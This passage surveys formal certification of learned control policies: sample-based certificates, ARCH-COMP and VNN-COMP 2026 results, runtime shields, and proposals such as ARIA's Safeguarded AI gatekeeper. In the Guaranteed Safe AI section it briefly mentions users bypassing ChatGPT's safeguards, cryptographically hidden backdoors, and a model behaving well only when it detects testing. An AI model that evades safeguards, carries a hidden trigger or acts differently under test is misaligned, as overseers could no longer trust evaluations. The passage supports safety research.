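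Interval models need a manageable number of states. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) handles larger state spaces by learning a small discrete model together with a new policy that imitates the original one. A model checker can analyse the small model, and the method bounds how far that model's behaviour differs from the environment's. The formal guarantees apply to the new policy, so a producer would have to ship that policy. The method distilled policies up to ten times faster than an earlier method of the same kind.

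### Certifying a policy in an unknown process

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, ask whether samples alone are enough to certify that a given policy reaches a target with probability 1. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, which assigns each state a non-negative number that falls by at least a fixed amount on average at every step outside the target.

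No number of samples fixed in advance is enough to tell whether a valid certificate exists. Suppose that in some state, the system stays where it is with probability 1 − ε and moves to the target with probability ε. It will reach the target eventually, so a valid certificate exists. But until the move has happened once, the data look exactly like data from a state with no exit, for which no certificate exists. Seeing the move with 95% probability takes about 3,000 samples if ε is 0.001 and about 3 million if it is 0.000001. Since nobody knows ε, nobody can say in advance how many samples are needed. Checking a given certificate from samples is impossible for the same reason.

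If p<sub>min</sub> is known, however, the producer can learn a model from samples and use the expected number of steps to the target as the certificate. In the learned model, this certificate falls by exactly 1 per step on average. Let B be the certificate's largest value and η the total error in the learned probabilities. In the true process, the certificate falls by at least 1 − ηB per step on average, so it is valid there if ηB is below 1.

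For example, suppose the learned model leaves a state for the target with probability 0.1, so the expected time to reach it is 10 steps. If the true probability is 0.09, the error is 0.01 for leaving and 0.01 for staying, so η = 0.02. The theorem guarantees a decrease of at least 0.8, and the actual decrease is 10 − 0.91 × 10 = 0.9.

The producer also has to decide, before knowing B, how accurate the model must be. The general bound requires η to be below (p<sub>min</sub>/2)<sup>D</sup>/D, where D is the largest number of steps that any state needs to reach the target by its shortest path. For p<sub>min</sub> = 0.1 and D = 10, that is about 10⁻¹⁴, and no realistic amount of data could make the model that accurate. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this exponential dependence on D.

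In their experiments they computed the certificate on one model and then changed the probabilities slightly to get the "true" one.

| Benchmark | Model error η | Largest expected time B | Guaranteed decrease | Actual smallest decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, 1% chance of each forward step | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| Cycle, one forward step at 1% | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, 10% chance of each forward step | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
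| Graph almost without cycles | 0.010 | 3.132 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Grid | 0.010 | 5.001 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Chain against a current | 0.010 | 15.695 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| Sparse model with 100 states | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

All seven certificates were valid in the changed model, although the theorem could guarantee only four of them. The guarantee is weak when one rare transition makes B large. But a producer who doesn't have the true probabilities can't see the last column.

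The value of p<sub>min</sub> can't come from the same samples, because a transition rarer than the assumed minimum is the kind of transition those samples miss. It has to come from knowledge of how the system works, so even methods that start from data depend on some engineering knowledge.

### A proof and a 95% guarantee

A deductive certificate has the form "if the world fits the model, the policy is safe". A statistical one adds a chance that the data were misleading. If a company buys 20 systems, each with a separate 95% guarantee, it should be prepared for one of the guarantees to be wrong. When the confidence level is much higher, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments, the assumptions about noise and independence are a bigger worry than the stated risk.

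A proof is valid even if the producer found it after a thousand failed attempts, but a statistical guarantee depends on how the producer collected the data. This is a problem for a recipient who doesn't trust the producer. If a producer's brakes fail 1% of the time, it could repeat a series of 300 tests until one series had no failures, probably within about 20 tries, and send the recipient only that one. A checker that sees only the data can't detect this. The recipient has to collect the data, have someone trustworthy collect it, or at least fix the test plan in advance.

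The "policy certificates" of reinforcement learning theory are also statistical guarantees, but they bound regret (lost reward) instead of risk. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* adds that when a policy is learned from a fixed set of past data, the guarantee also depends on how well the data cover the states the policy will visit. If the data miss some of those states entirely, more data from other states won't help without further assumptions.

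### The open-world objection

All of these methods rest on an unproved assumption about the world. The objection is that nobody can check this assumption in open-ended settings, because there is no end to what might happen. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) makes a version of this point about existing methods, many of which presuppose an accurate model of whatever affects safety. He writes that such assumptions "collapse" in open-ended settings. His example is a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts, which the robot has never seen, drive there.

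One reply is to widen the model to cover more possibilities, as in the car model that includes brake failure. This works well when the model includes a quantity but the engineer is unsure of its value. It doesn't help with the forklift, because the model has no forklift, and so no forklift speed to overestimate. The engineer could instead assume that an obstacle may appear anywhere at any time, but then the robot can hardly move, like the car whose brakes could fail at any time.

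Another reply is to detect departures from the model during operation. For the car at d = 3 and v = 3, a monitor would detect the failed brake one step later, at d = 0 and v = 3, when no action can prevent the crash. If the car started at d = 6 at the same speed, the monitor would detect the failure at d = 3, and full braking would still stop the car in time. So a monitor needs a safety margin, which has to be calculated from a model that already allows for the failure or something at least as bad. A monitor can also detect only the departures that show up in its sensor data. If the robot can't see round the corner, its observations fit the model until the forklift is in front of it.

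Delgrange proposes continuously measuring how reliable the learned model is in each region, and marking the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. This is sensible because it turns an unknown danger into a known gap in the data. But the proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and Akshay and colleagues' result still applies, because a forklift that passes once a month can be missing from the data for a long time.

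He also suggests that a language model could write new formal models when a robot meets unfamiliar surroundings, and that a verifier could check them against the specification. The verifier might find a contradiction, but it could not detect that a model leaves out a real object, such as a forklift. The producer's software would also be choosing the model, which is the recipient's job in a proof-carrying policy.

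The most convincing reply is to restrict the policy to places that people have built to fit a model. Railways already do this. A train may travel only as far as the signalling system has authorized, and the operator keeps other traffic off the line, so a model with one train, a slope and a stopping point leaves out little that matters. A warehouse operator can do the same by putting a gate across the shortcut or banning forklifts from it. An inspector can then check the assumption, for example by seeing whether the gate is closed. Nobody can control the whole of society this way, which is why models of society or of human harm are much more disputed.

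Because of this restriction, the certificate is valid only where the gates are. The objection therefore seems right for a delivery robot on an ordinary street, but much weaker for the same robot in a closed warehouse. It also applies to testing, because a test on a dry road shows little about driving on ice. A proof at least comes with a written list of its assumptions, so an engineer who learns that the brakes can fail knows which threshold to recalculate.

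## What kinds of systems and properties have been certified

Even when everyone accepts the model, a proof is possible only if the system is small enough for the available tools, and the size limit depends largely on the property being proved. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly competition for proofs about neural networks that control physical systems. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents a method meant for larger systems. The table lists their results alongside older ones and shows roughly how far each kind of proof had progressed by late 2026.

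| Property | System | State variables | Policy network | Time covered | Computing time | What the recipient gets | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a height and stay there | quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 units | 5 s | 33 s | verdict | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Never be unsafe, no shield | aircraft avoiding a level intruder | 3, plus the last advisory | 270 units | unlimited | up to 21 min | envelope proof and verdict | Teuber and colleagues |
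| Never be unsafe, simple backup program | oscillator | 18 | any | unlimited | — | polynomial certificate and shield | Zhu and colleagues |
| Never be unsafe, learned backup policy | quadrotor under a ceiling | 10 | any | unlimited | 0.62 ms per action | shield | Yun and colleagues |
| Converge to a target | planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | layers of 8 units | unlimited | 0.8 h | Lyapunov function and 20 million boxes | Shi and colleagues |
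| Reach a target safely | docking spacecraft | 4 | 2 layers of 20 units per stage | until arrival | 7.7 h, with training | one certificate per stage | Mandal and colleagues |
| Reach a target safely with probability above 90% | linear system with random disturbances | 2 | 2 layers of 128 units | unlimited | up to 3 h, with training | supermartingale | Žikelić and colleagues |
| Probability of a collision | simplified computer game | 40,960 states in all | any | unlimited | 22 min | computed probability | Gross and Spieker |

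The proof for the quadrotor with 12 state variables covers only five seconds and comes without a certificate. Most proofs without a time limit concern systems with fewer variables. Harapanahalli and colleagues' contraction proof reached ten variables. Zhu and colleagues' shield reached 18, but its proof covers a short backup program rather than the network.

### The ARCH-COMP results of 2026

ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verification tools, ran its neural network controller category for the eighth time in 2026. Each task consists of equations of motion, a trained network, a box of starting states and a requirement covering a fixed period of between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The tools use reachability analysis, which computes sets guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach from the box at each moment. If these sets meet the requirement, the tool has verified the task. If the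 tool finds a run that breaks the requirement, it has falsified the task. Otherwise the result is unknown. The organizers run all the tools on one server and compare verdicts and times, but they don't ask for a certificate that a separate program could check.

There were 12 tasks, some with several variants, which makes 23 instances. Not every tool attempted every instance.

| Tool | Attempted | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
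|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

CORA's developers shrank the box of starting states for one of the tool's 14 successes. Excluding that success, the tools together settled 21 of the 23 instances, verifying 14 and falsifying 7.

The results for immrax aren't fully comparable with those of the other tools. In the competition, a controller observes the state at fixed intervals and holds its action in between, but immrax models the action as changing continuously. For the single pendulum, the other three tools verified the controller, while immrax found a violation. All four tools analyzed the same network and pendulum, so whether the system is safe depends on how often the controller acts. For attitude control, the competition report lists immrax's result as falsified in its table but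 as verified in its text.

The quadrotor has to climb to a height of about 1 metre and stay within 6 centimetres of it. Its starting position and velocity can each be off by up to 0.4 in every direction, but its starting angles and rotation rates are exactly zero, so only six of the 12 variables vary at the start. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting box into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a box a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables, which has a trillionth of the volume.

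Two instances remain open. One is a cart that balances a pole, where the controller acts 500 times in ten seconds. CORA verified it only for a smaller starting box, with sides 40% as long and about 2.6% of the volume. The other is a docking spacecraft. It must obey nearly the same kind of speed limit as the spacecraft Mandal and colleagues certified, but it starts much further away and its network has two layers of 256 units. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit for the difficulty. The starting box also leaves little margin. In its nearest corner, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396, so even a small overestimate of its speed makes the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

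The tasks were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same instances. JuliaReach became faster, for example cutting one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Two years earlier, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) still reported better verification results than the year before and speed-ups of up to tenfold. Only two instances remain unsolved, so the lack of newly solved instances may be due to the choice of tasks. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and harder requirements.

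Marzari and colleagues write in their survey that proofs over many steps lack standardized benchmarks. That seems too strong, given eight rounds of ARCH-COMP. The claim is closer to true for reinforcement learning, because Sasaki and colleagues mention it as the training method for only two of the 12 tasks. Designers trained several of the other networks to imitate a conventional controller.

### Collision avoidance with the aircraft in the loop

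*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still uses checks on single runs of the ACAS Xu networks. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which gives 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Some of these problems took days to solve when researchers first posed them. None includes the aircraft's motion.

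ARCH-COMP has a closed-loop counterpart called VerticalCAS, in which nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The analysis repeats four steps for each second of the encounter:

1. The previous advisory determines which of the nine networks is active.
2. The tool bounds that network's nine outputs over the current set of states. If the same advisory has the best score everywhere in the set, the set can stay whole. Otherwise the tool has to follow each possible advisory separately.
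3. The pilot accelerates in response, and the equations of motion give the next set of heights and climb rates.
4. The tool tests whether the aircraft are still more than 100 feet apart in height.

The pilot can often choose among three accelerations each second, so there can be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences in ten seconds. The tools avoided checking them all by always using either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. Neither method covers everything the pilot could do, since another acceleration could lead to a different advisory later.

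At the start, the intruder is between 129 and 133 feet below, and the aircraft is descending at one of four speeds.

| Descent at the start (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach each took less than half a second per result. Most of the violations were unavoidable whatever the networks advised, because the strongest acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. If an aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 28.5 feet per second, and immediately pulls up as hard as it can, it is 105.9 feet above the intruder after one second and 93.5 feet after two. At 25.5 feet per second, the height difference after two seconds is 99.5 feet. No advisory could have met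 the requirement in either case. Better advice could have helped only in the falsified case at 22.5 feet per second. Even that violation isn't yet a near-collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

Bak and Tran's closed-loop study of ACAS Xu searched for collisions from any permitted starting state, while the VerticalCAS tools track aircraft from a four-foot range of starting heights for ten seconds.

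### Larger networks in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP 2026 covered 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. Wehbe and Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. The organizers rarely know the right answer in advance, so they usually notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A proof log would have allowed a separate check of Vibecheck, which an AI system largely wrote, but the rules do not require one.

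The organizers also tightened their test for counterexamples. Earlier rounds allowed a small numerical tolerance, so a proof of a property and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. Now a counterexample has to violate the original property without any tolerance before the organizers use it against another tool's proof.

The networks are far larger than those in ARCH-COMP. One image classifier has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, although some of its verification problems change only one pixel. Two benchmarks test certificates for closed loops. The first combines safety certificates, policies and dynamics into single networks for systems with two to six state variables, and checks whether the safe set excludes violations and whether the system stays inside it. The second tests a Lyapunov function for a planar quadrotor with six state variables, but it replaces the equations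 of motion with a small neural network, so a proof applies to that approximation and not directly to the original equations.

Verifiers can still time out on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. To prepare a benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six such classifiers, and 2,994 problems timed out at the 1,000-second limit. Widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3% in one pair of classifiers trained on the same task, but made practically no difference in another pair.

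### Why difficulty grows

With more state variables, a tool may have to split its set in more directions, and the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of directions. A tool can avoid splitting along variables that hardly affect the result, as CROWN-Reach did for the quadrotor, but it has to identify them first.

Errors build up over longer times, because each set has to contain the previous overestimate as well as the new one. Suppose a system rotates a square of possible states by 45 degrees per step without enlarging it. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to enclose the tilted square in a box √2 times as wide. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the true set. The ARCH-COMP tools reduce this effect with more flexible shapes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the motion by polynomials with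 a bounded error. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the cart and pole so hard. An inductive certificate avoids this buildup of errors.

The worst-case time also grows exponentially with the size of the network, but training can matter more than size. The ARCH-COMP navigation task has two controllers, each with two layers of 64 units. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of inputs. CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets.

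Camera images add thousands of inputs, and a closed-loop model must also predict the image in every state. No simple equation gives the pixels of a runway, so one VNN-COMP benchmark, for a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line, uses a generator network. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. With the generator attached to the controller, the verifier has only four inputs to consider. The task is to show that the controller's output stays close to a set of linear formulas, which can then replace the controller in an analysis of the aircraft's motion. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include puddles or a low sun, so the generator becomes part of the trusted base.

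### A shield with a learned backup policy

Yun and colleagues start with a small base set in which a simple controller can keep the system forever, and a backup policy that tries to bring the system there. A state is acceptable if the backup policy brings the system from that state to the base set within a fixed time without entering an unsafe state. This avoids having to search for a large invariant in advance.

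For the braking car, the backup policy would be full braking, and the base set would be all states in which the car has stopped without crashing. At d = 9 and v = 3, accelerating leads to d = 5 and v = 4. From there, full braking takes the car to d = 2, then 0, then −1, so the shield rejects the acceleration. The invariant d ≥ v(v−1)/2 gives the same answer, but nobody has to find that formula to run the simulation.

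Training has two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning produces the backup policy. The policy's value in a state is βᴺ, with β slightly below 1, if it safely reaches the base set in N steps, and zero if it fails. It learns to get there quickly, which makes more states acceptable. Only the base set needs a proof, because the shield simulates the backup policy from the current state during operation. A small Lyapunov region around an equilibrium is enough for the base set.

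In the second phase, reinforcement learning trains the main policy with the shield in place. The shield calculates how changing the current action would affect the simulated backup run and expresses the result as linear inequalities on the action. It then replaces the network's action with the closest one that satisfies them. Because this calculation is differentiable, the network can learn from the corrected actions.

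If the system starts in an acceptable state, the theorem guarantees that it stays safe forever, whatever the main network does. The theorem assumes that the equations of motion are known exactly and contain no randomness, and that the action enters them linearly. The shield tests the backup run only at a finite number of moments, so safety between those moments also depends on the system changing slowly enough relative to the control rate.

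Yun and colleagues ran experiments on a vehicle that must stay in its lane (three state variables) and a quadrotor that flies a loop under a 3-metre ceiling (ten state variables). Each has a path to follow that leaves the safe region, so the policy has to deviate from it. The researchers trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy in 1,000 runs.

| Method | Vehicle, sideways error (m) | Vehicle, safe runs | Quadrotor, position error (m) | Quadrotor, safe runs |
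|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield, learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |
| Shield, conventional backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| MPS, an older method with a safety guarantee | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
| Explicit barrier function | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations, no guarantee | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| Small penalty, no guarantee | 0.53 | 1.8% | 1.00 | 47.3% |

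The learned backup policy roughly halves the error compared with a conventional one. Near the ceiling, it can recover from 69% of the relevant states, compared with 36% for the conventional policy. Yun and colleagues say earlier provably safe methods struggle in the range of ten state variables, but two of those methods also kept the quadrotor safe in every run. The new method's advantage is that it follows the path much more closely. The vehicle results for MPS show that a guarantee may not hold when the test differs from the theorem's assumptions.

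Training took about 13 hours for the quadrotor. Adding two walls alongside the ceiling nearly tripled the number of inequalities but increased the time per action only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. In a straightforward implementation, the time needed to simulate the backup run grows with the cube of the number of state variables. Doubling the number of variables therefore makes the simulation take about eight times as long, whereas it would square the number of points in a grid.

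This efficiency comes from checking safety while the policy runs instead of beforehand. When Yun and colleagues removed the shield from the trained quadrotor policy, none of the runs were safe. The recipient therefore has to keep the shield running and trust its model, its simulation and the program that solves the inequalities. All the tests were simulations using the same known equations, so they don't show how well the method works in wind or with a worn motor.

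### Requirements without an accepted formal definition

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that robot specifications start from statements that are true or false in each state. Their example is a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. For real-valued quantities, the statement is usually that a function of the state is above a threshold.

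"Never harm anyone" has the same form as "never enter the conference room while it is busy", but a program can easily check whether a robot is in the conference room. To check for harm, it would need a rule that decides, for every possible state, whether somebody has been harmed. No such rule is generally accepted for open-ended tasks, such as those of a household or medical assistant, where harm may depend on a person's health or wishes and may appear only much later. The same problem arises with requiring a system to be honest or to do what the user meant. Engineers can certify a substitute, such as a speed limit near people, but the proof then covers only that substitute.

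A VNN-COMP benchmark about chatbots shows how narrow a substitute property can be. One of its two data sets is meant to help prevent harmful medical advice. The benchmark represents example sentences and their rewordings as lists of 30 numbers, with a box drawn around each group. The verifier has to show that a classifier with 128 hidden units gives the desired label everywhere in the box. Such a classifier could screen messages before they reach a larger model. The proof doesn't cover the program that turns sentences into numbers, rewordings that fall outside the box, or the advice itself.

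There appears to be no closed-loop certificate for a policy based on a large language model, in any environment. ARCH-COMP has no such task, and Marzari and colleagues list policies built on Transformers, the type of network behind these models, as an open problem. One reason is that many verifiers rely on networks being piecewise linear, and the attention mechanism isn't. Another is that the action depends on a history of varying length, so a proof would have to cover every history that could occur. Marzari and colleagues note that even for simpler networks with memory, the usual methods include internal states that no real history could produce, which causes false alarms. The two Transformers in a VNN-COMP image benchmark have at most three layers and 76,000 parameters, and the benchmark's designers had to simplify them to make verification feasible.

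A limited certificate may still be possible for a language model. Gross and Spieker's method works with networks of almost any size, so it could calculate a language model's exact probability of failure if the model chose moves on a small grid from a fixed description of the current state, with no memory of earlier moves. The result would apply only to that grid and that description, not to the model's behaviour as a general assistant.

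## Proposals to make certificates a condition of deployment

Necula and Lee's kernel ran code only if it came with a valid proof. Since 2024, a group of researchers has argued for a similar rule for advanced AI, under which nobody would deploy a powerful system until a checker had accepted a certificate of its safety. Certifying such a system would be much harder than certifying a packet filter, because the model used in the proof might have to cover the people and institutions the system affects, and somebody would have to formally define harm to them.

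### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave this family of proposals its name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Some of the 17 authors also build the tools described in earlier sections. Abate works on supermartingale certificates, and Barrett helped add proof production to Marabou.

A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

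- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. It should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society sets the level of risk by collective deliberation.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

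Each component comes in stronger and weaker grades. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which a supermartingale provides. The weakest is an estimate of such a bound that approaches the right value with more computation. If the calculation stops early, this estimate may be too low, so it isn't a certificate in the sense of the earlier sections.

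The world model can be a single model, a set of candidates like Fulton and Platzer's list, or a probability distribution over models. The specification can also be a set or a distribution, possibly a learned one, because a single formal definition of harm is hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues mention theoretical definitions of harm and causation that could be used, and say an engineer can sometimes define harm for one context instead.

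Their case for the approach starts from the limits of testing. A red team that finds no dangerous behaviour may have missed it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. In the worst case, somebody has planted a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then.

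Testing can support an estimate of a failure rate, but only under assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This isn't certain, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. The conclusion also no longer holds if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A proof has the same weakness unless its model allows for aggressive drivers.

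They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for models and calculations but weaker evidence for certificates, because engineers reduced failures mostly with safety margins and inspections, without machine-checked proofs.

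Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of proof once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability. This part of their proposal would turn a research method into a condition of deployment.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, took up the idea in a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI system within agreed limits. The workflow has four steps:

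1. Frontier models help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a specification. Every change goes through human review, as changes to important software do.
2. Further training turns a frontier model into a network that is easier to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that this network meets the specification, and writes a certificate.
4. A checker, itself formally verified, examines the certificate. If it accepts, the operator deploys the network.

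The gatekeeper's condition is that the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p from every initial condition in a given family. Dalrymple contrasts this with the usual evaluation, in which a developer samples a model's answers to a list of questions and ships the model if few enough are unsafe. The two tests can disagree when a few starting states carry most of the risk. Suppose one starting state in a thousand leads to certain disaster and the others are harmless. With a limit of 1%, the system would pass a test of average risk, which is 0.1%, but fail the gatekeeper's test, because the risk from that one state is 100%.

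His example of a specification compares two versions of the same future, one with the AI controller and one in which it does nothing. It limits the following probability to less than one in 10,000:

P(somebody is harmed with the controller who would not have been harmed without it).

Suppose a controller for an electricity grid responds to a storm by cutting off a small district to save a large one. The people in the small district would have kept their power if the controller had done nothing, so they count as harmed, however many others it protected. If such storms are common enough, the controller breaks the specification even though it reduces total harm. A designer could change the formula to allow this, but would then have to decide how many people the large district must have to justify cutting off the small one. The designer also has to define "doing nothing" for a grid that can't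 run without some controller.

Dalrymple wanted the programme's proof language to support certificates such as barrier functions, reach-avoid supermartingales, contraction measures and the branch-and-bound records of neural network verifiers. In effect, he proposed applying the methods used for pendulums and small drones to power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. The programme was to demonstrate its methods in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

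In the first thesis, Dalrymple also hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade rival developers to use frontier AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, whether they would agree depends on how long the restriction lasts and how much they earn meanwhile. He aimed for a restriction of less than 15 years, during which developers would earn more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. Certified systems would then help defend against any dangerous AI that remained outside the agreement.

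### The change of course in 2026

The second thesis (Ammann, 2026) appeared on 20 May 2026. By then, Ammann had taken over as programme director and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

| | First thesis, 2024 | Second thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | a society that can better withstand AI-driven threats |
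| Machine learning | £18m for a non-profit organisation | cancelled, with the money moved to tooling |
| Tooling | language and platform for models, specifications and proofs | larger version, designed for many AI agents working in parallel |
| Applications | grids, supply chains, clinical trials, telecommunications | cybersecurity first, physical systems later |

Ammann gives two reasons. The first is that frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, which led ARIA to move the £18m from fine-tuning models to tooling. Presumably, general-purpose models had become good enough at formal work that a separate training effort seemed a poor use of the money. The second is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

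Cybersecurity came first because the need is urgent and the method has already worked there. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 operating system kernel withstood sustained red-team attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was the effort of proving, which rises steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI to reduce it.

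The cancelled machine learning area was the closest to proof-carrying policies. Its task was to train a controller for a complex simulated system, with provable limits on risk and better performance than uncertified alternatives. Other areas retain some of this work. The tooling area still covers neural certificates, and Ammann wants its database to store each certificate with the model it depends on and any counterexamples. The applications area may fund a closed-loop system that combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the combination. This resembles the shields described in earlier sections more than a certified network that runs alone.

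The programme also funds research on how to pass certificates between organisations. A regulator who accepts a company's proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in use, and cryptography can provide part of the evidence. FlashProve, a prototype described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve* (2026), proves which language model produced a reply, but its overhead is about 72 times per graphics processor.

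Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027. Ammann leaves open whether the programme will call for applications again before then. Ammann also leaves open whether people will still be able to steer frontier models reliably through 2030, which affects how much help the programme can expect from those models.

Neither of her two reasons is that modelling the world turned out to be impossible, but the new first target is the field where modelling is easiest.

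### Can anyone model the dangers that matter?

The supporters' best argument applies the idea behind proof-carrying code to AI. A powerful AI system does the difficult search for a proof, a small program checks it, and people focus on the specification and the world model. If this works, more capable AI makes safety proofs easier to produce without making the checker less reliable. The approach would work even with a dishonest AI system, as long as that system did not influence the world model or the specification.

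Omohundro, who published an early proposal of this kind with Max Tegmark in 2023, also argues that a complex system without a formal safety proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness in it. Recent bug-hunting results support him on software. His argument is a reason to want a proof, but it doesn't mean one is possible for a system that acts on people.

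Andrew Dickson makes the best-known case against the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He compares guaranteed safe AI with the calculations structural engineers use to model forces and estimate tolerances in buildings and bridges. Those calculations are useful, but Dalrymple and colleagues want to go far beyond them by adding a formal definition of safety and deriving very strong guarantees from it. Dickson objects that the threats people worry about most can't be modelled well enough to support such guarantees.

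This objection is hard to avoid because guaranteed safe AI, by definition, requires a model that includes every effect relevant to the specification. For a train, these effects are mostly distances and speeds. An AI system that designs drugs would need a model of human biology good enough to predict side effects, and one that advises a government would need a model of how voters and other governments react. Widening the model to allow more reactions doesn't help, because a model that allows human bodies or governments to react in any way at all can't rule out a disaster.

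In a reply to Dickson's essay, Omohundro and Tegmark's side argues that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified. This is a good answer to the common objection that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. A programmer can still write programs whose loops obviously end, as was required of Necula and Lee's filters. The physical equivalent is a system confined to a closed warehouse or a railway. The reply also concedes that replacing today's technology with provably safe versions may involve great hardship and loss of life.

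In the drug example, this strategy would require a proof about the machine that makes the molecule, not about the molecule itself. Nobody can prove that a new molecule is harmless to everyone, but an engineer might prove that the machine only makes molecules on an approved list. That proof needs a model of the machine, which people built, but not of the human body. Biologists would still have to draw up the list, and the certificate wouldn't stop an attacker who owns an uncertified machine.

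Dickson's objection seems decisive, at least with current knowledge, against a certificate that an AI adviser or assistant will never harm anyone. It is much weaker against certificates for particular barriers, such as a lock, a network gateway or the software that controls a machine. But a rule that required certificates only for such barriers would be considerably weaker than intended in the first ARIA thesis, because the AI system behind the barrier would have no certificate.

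A mandatory rule also works only if nearly everyone follows it. A developer who skips the certificate saves time and can sell a system for tasks that nobody can model. In his game-theoretic argument, Dalrymple assumed that certified systems would earn enough to make cooperation attractive, but nobody has yet tested this with a certified system at the scale he had in mind.

### What proofs cost when AI writes them

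The supporters' claim about cost has held up much better than the hope of an agreement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that earlier projects typically needed 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code, and the larger ones took experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification mainstream, but noted that it was still uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early test in which the coding agent Claude Code completed many complex proof steps by itself, although an expert still had to manage the project.

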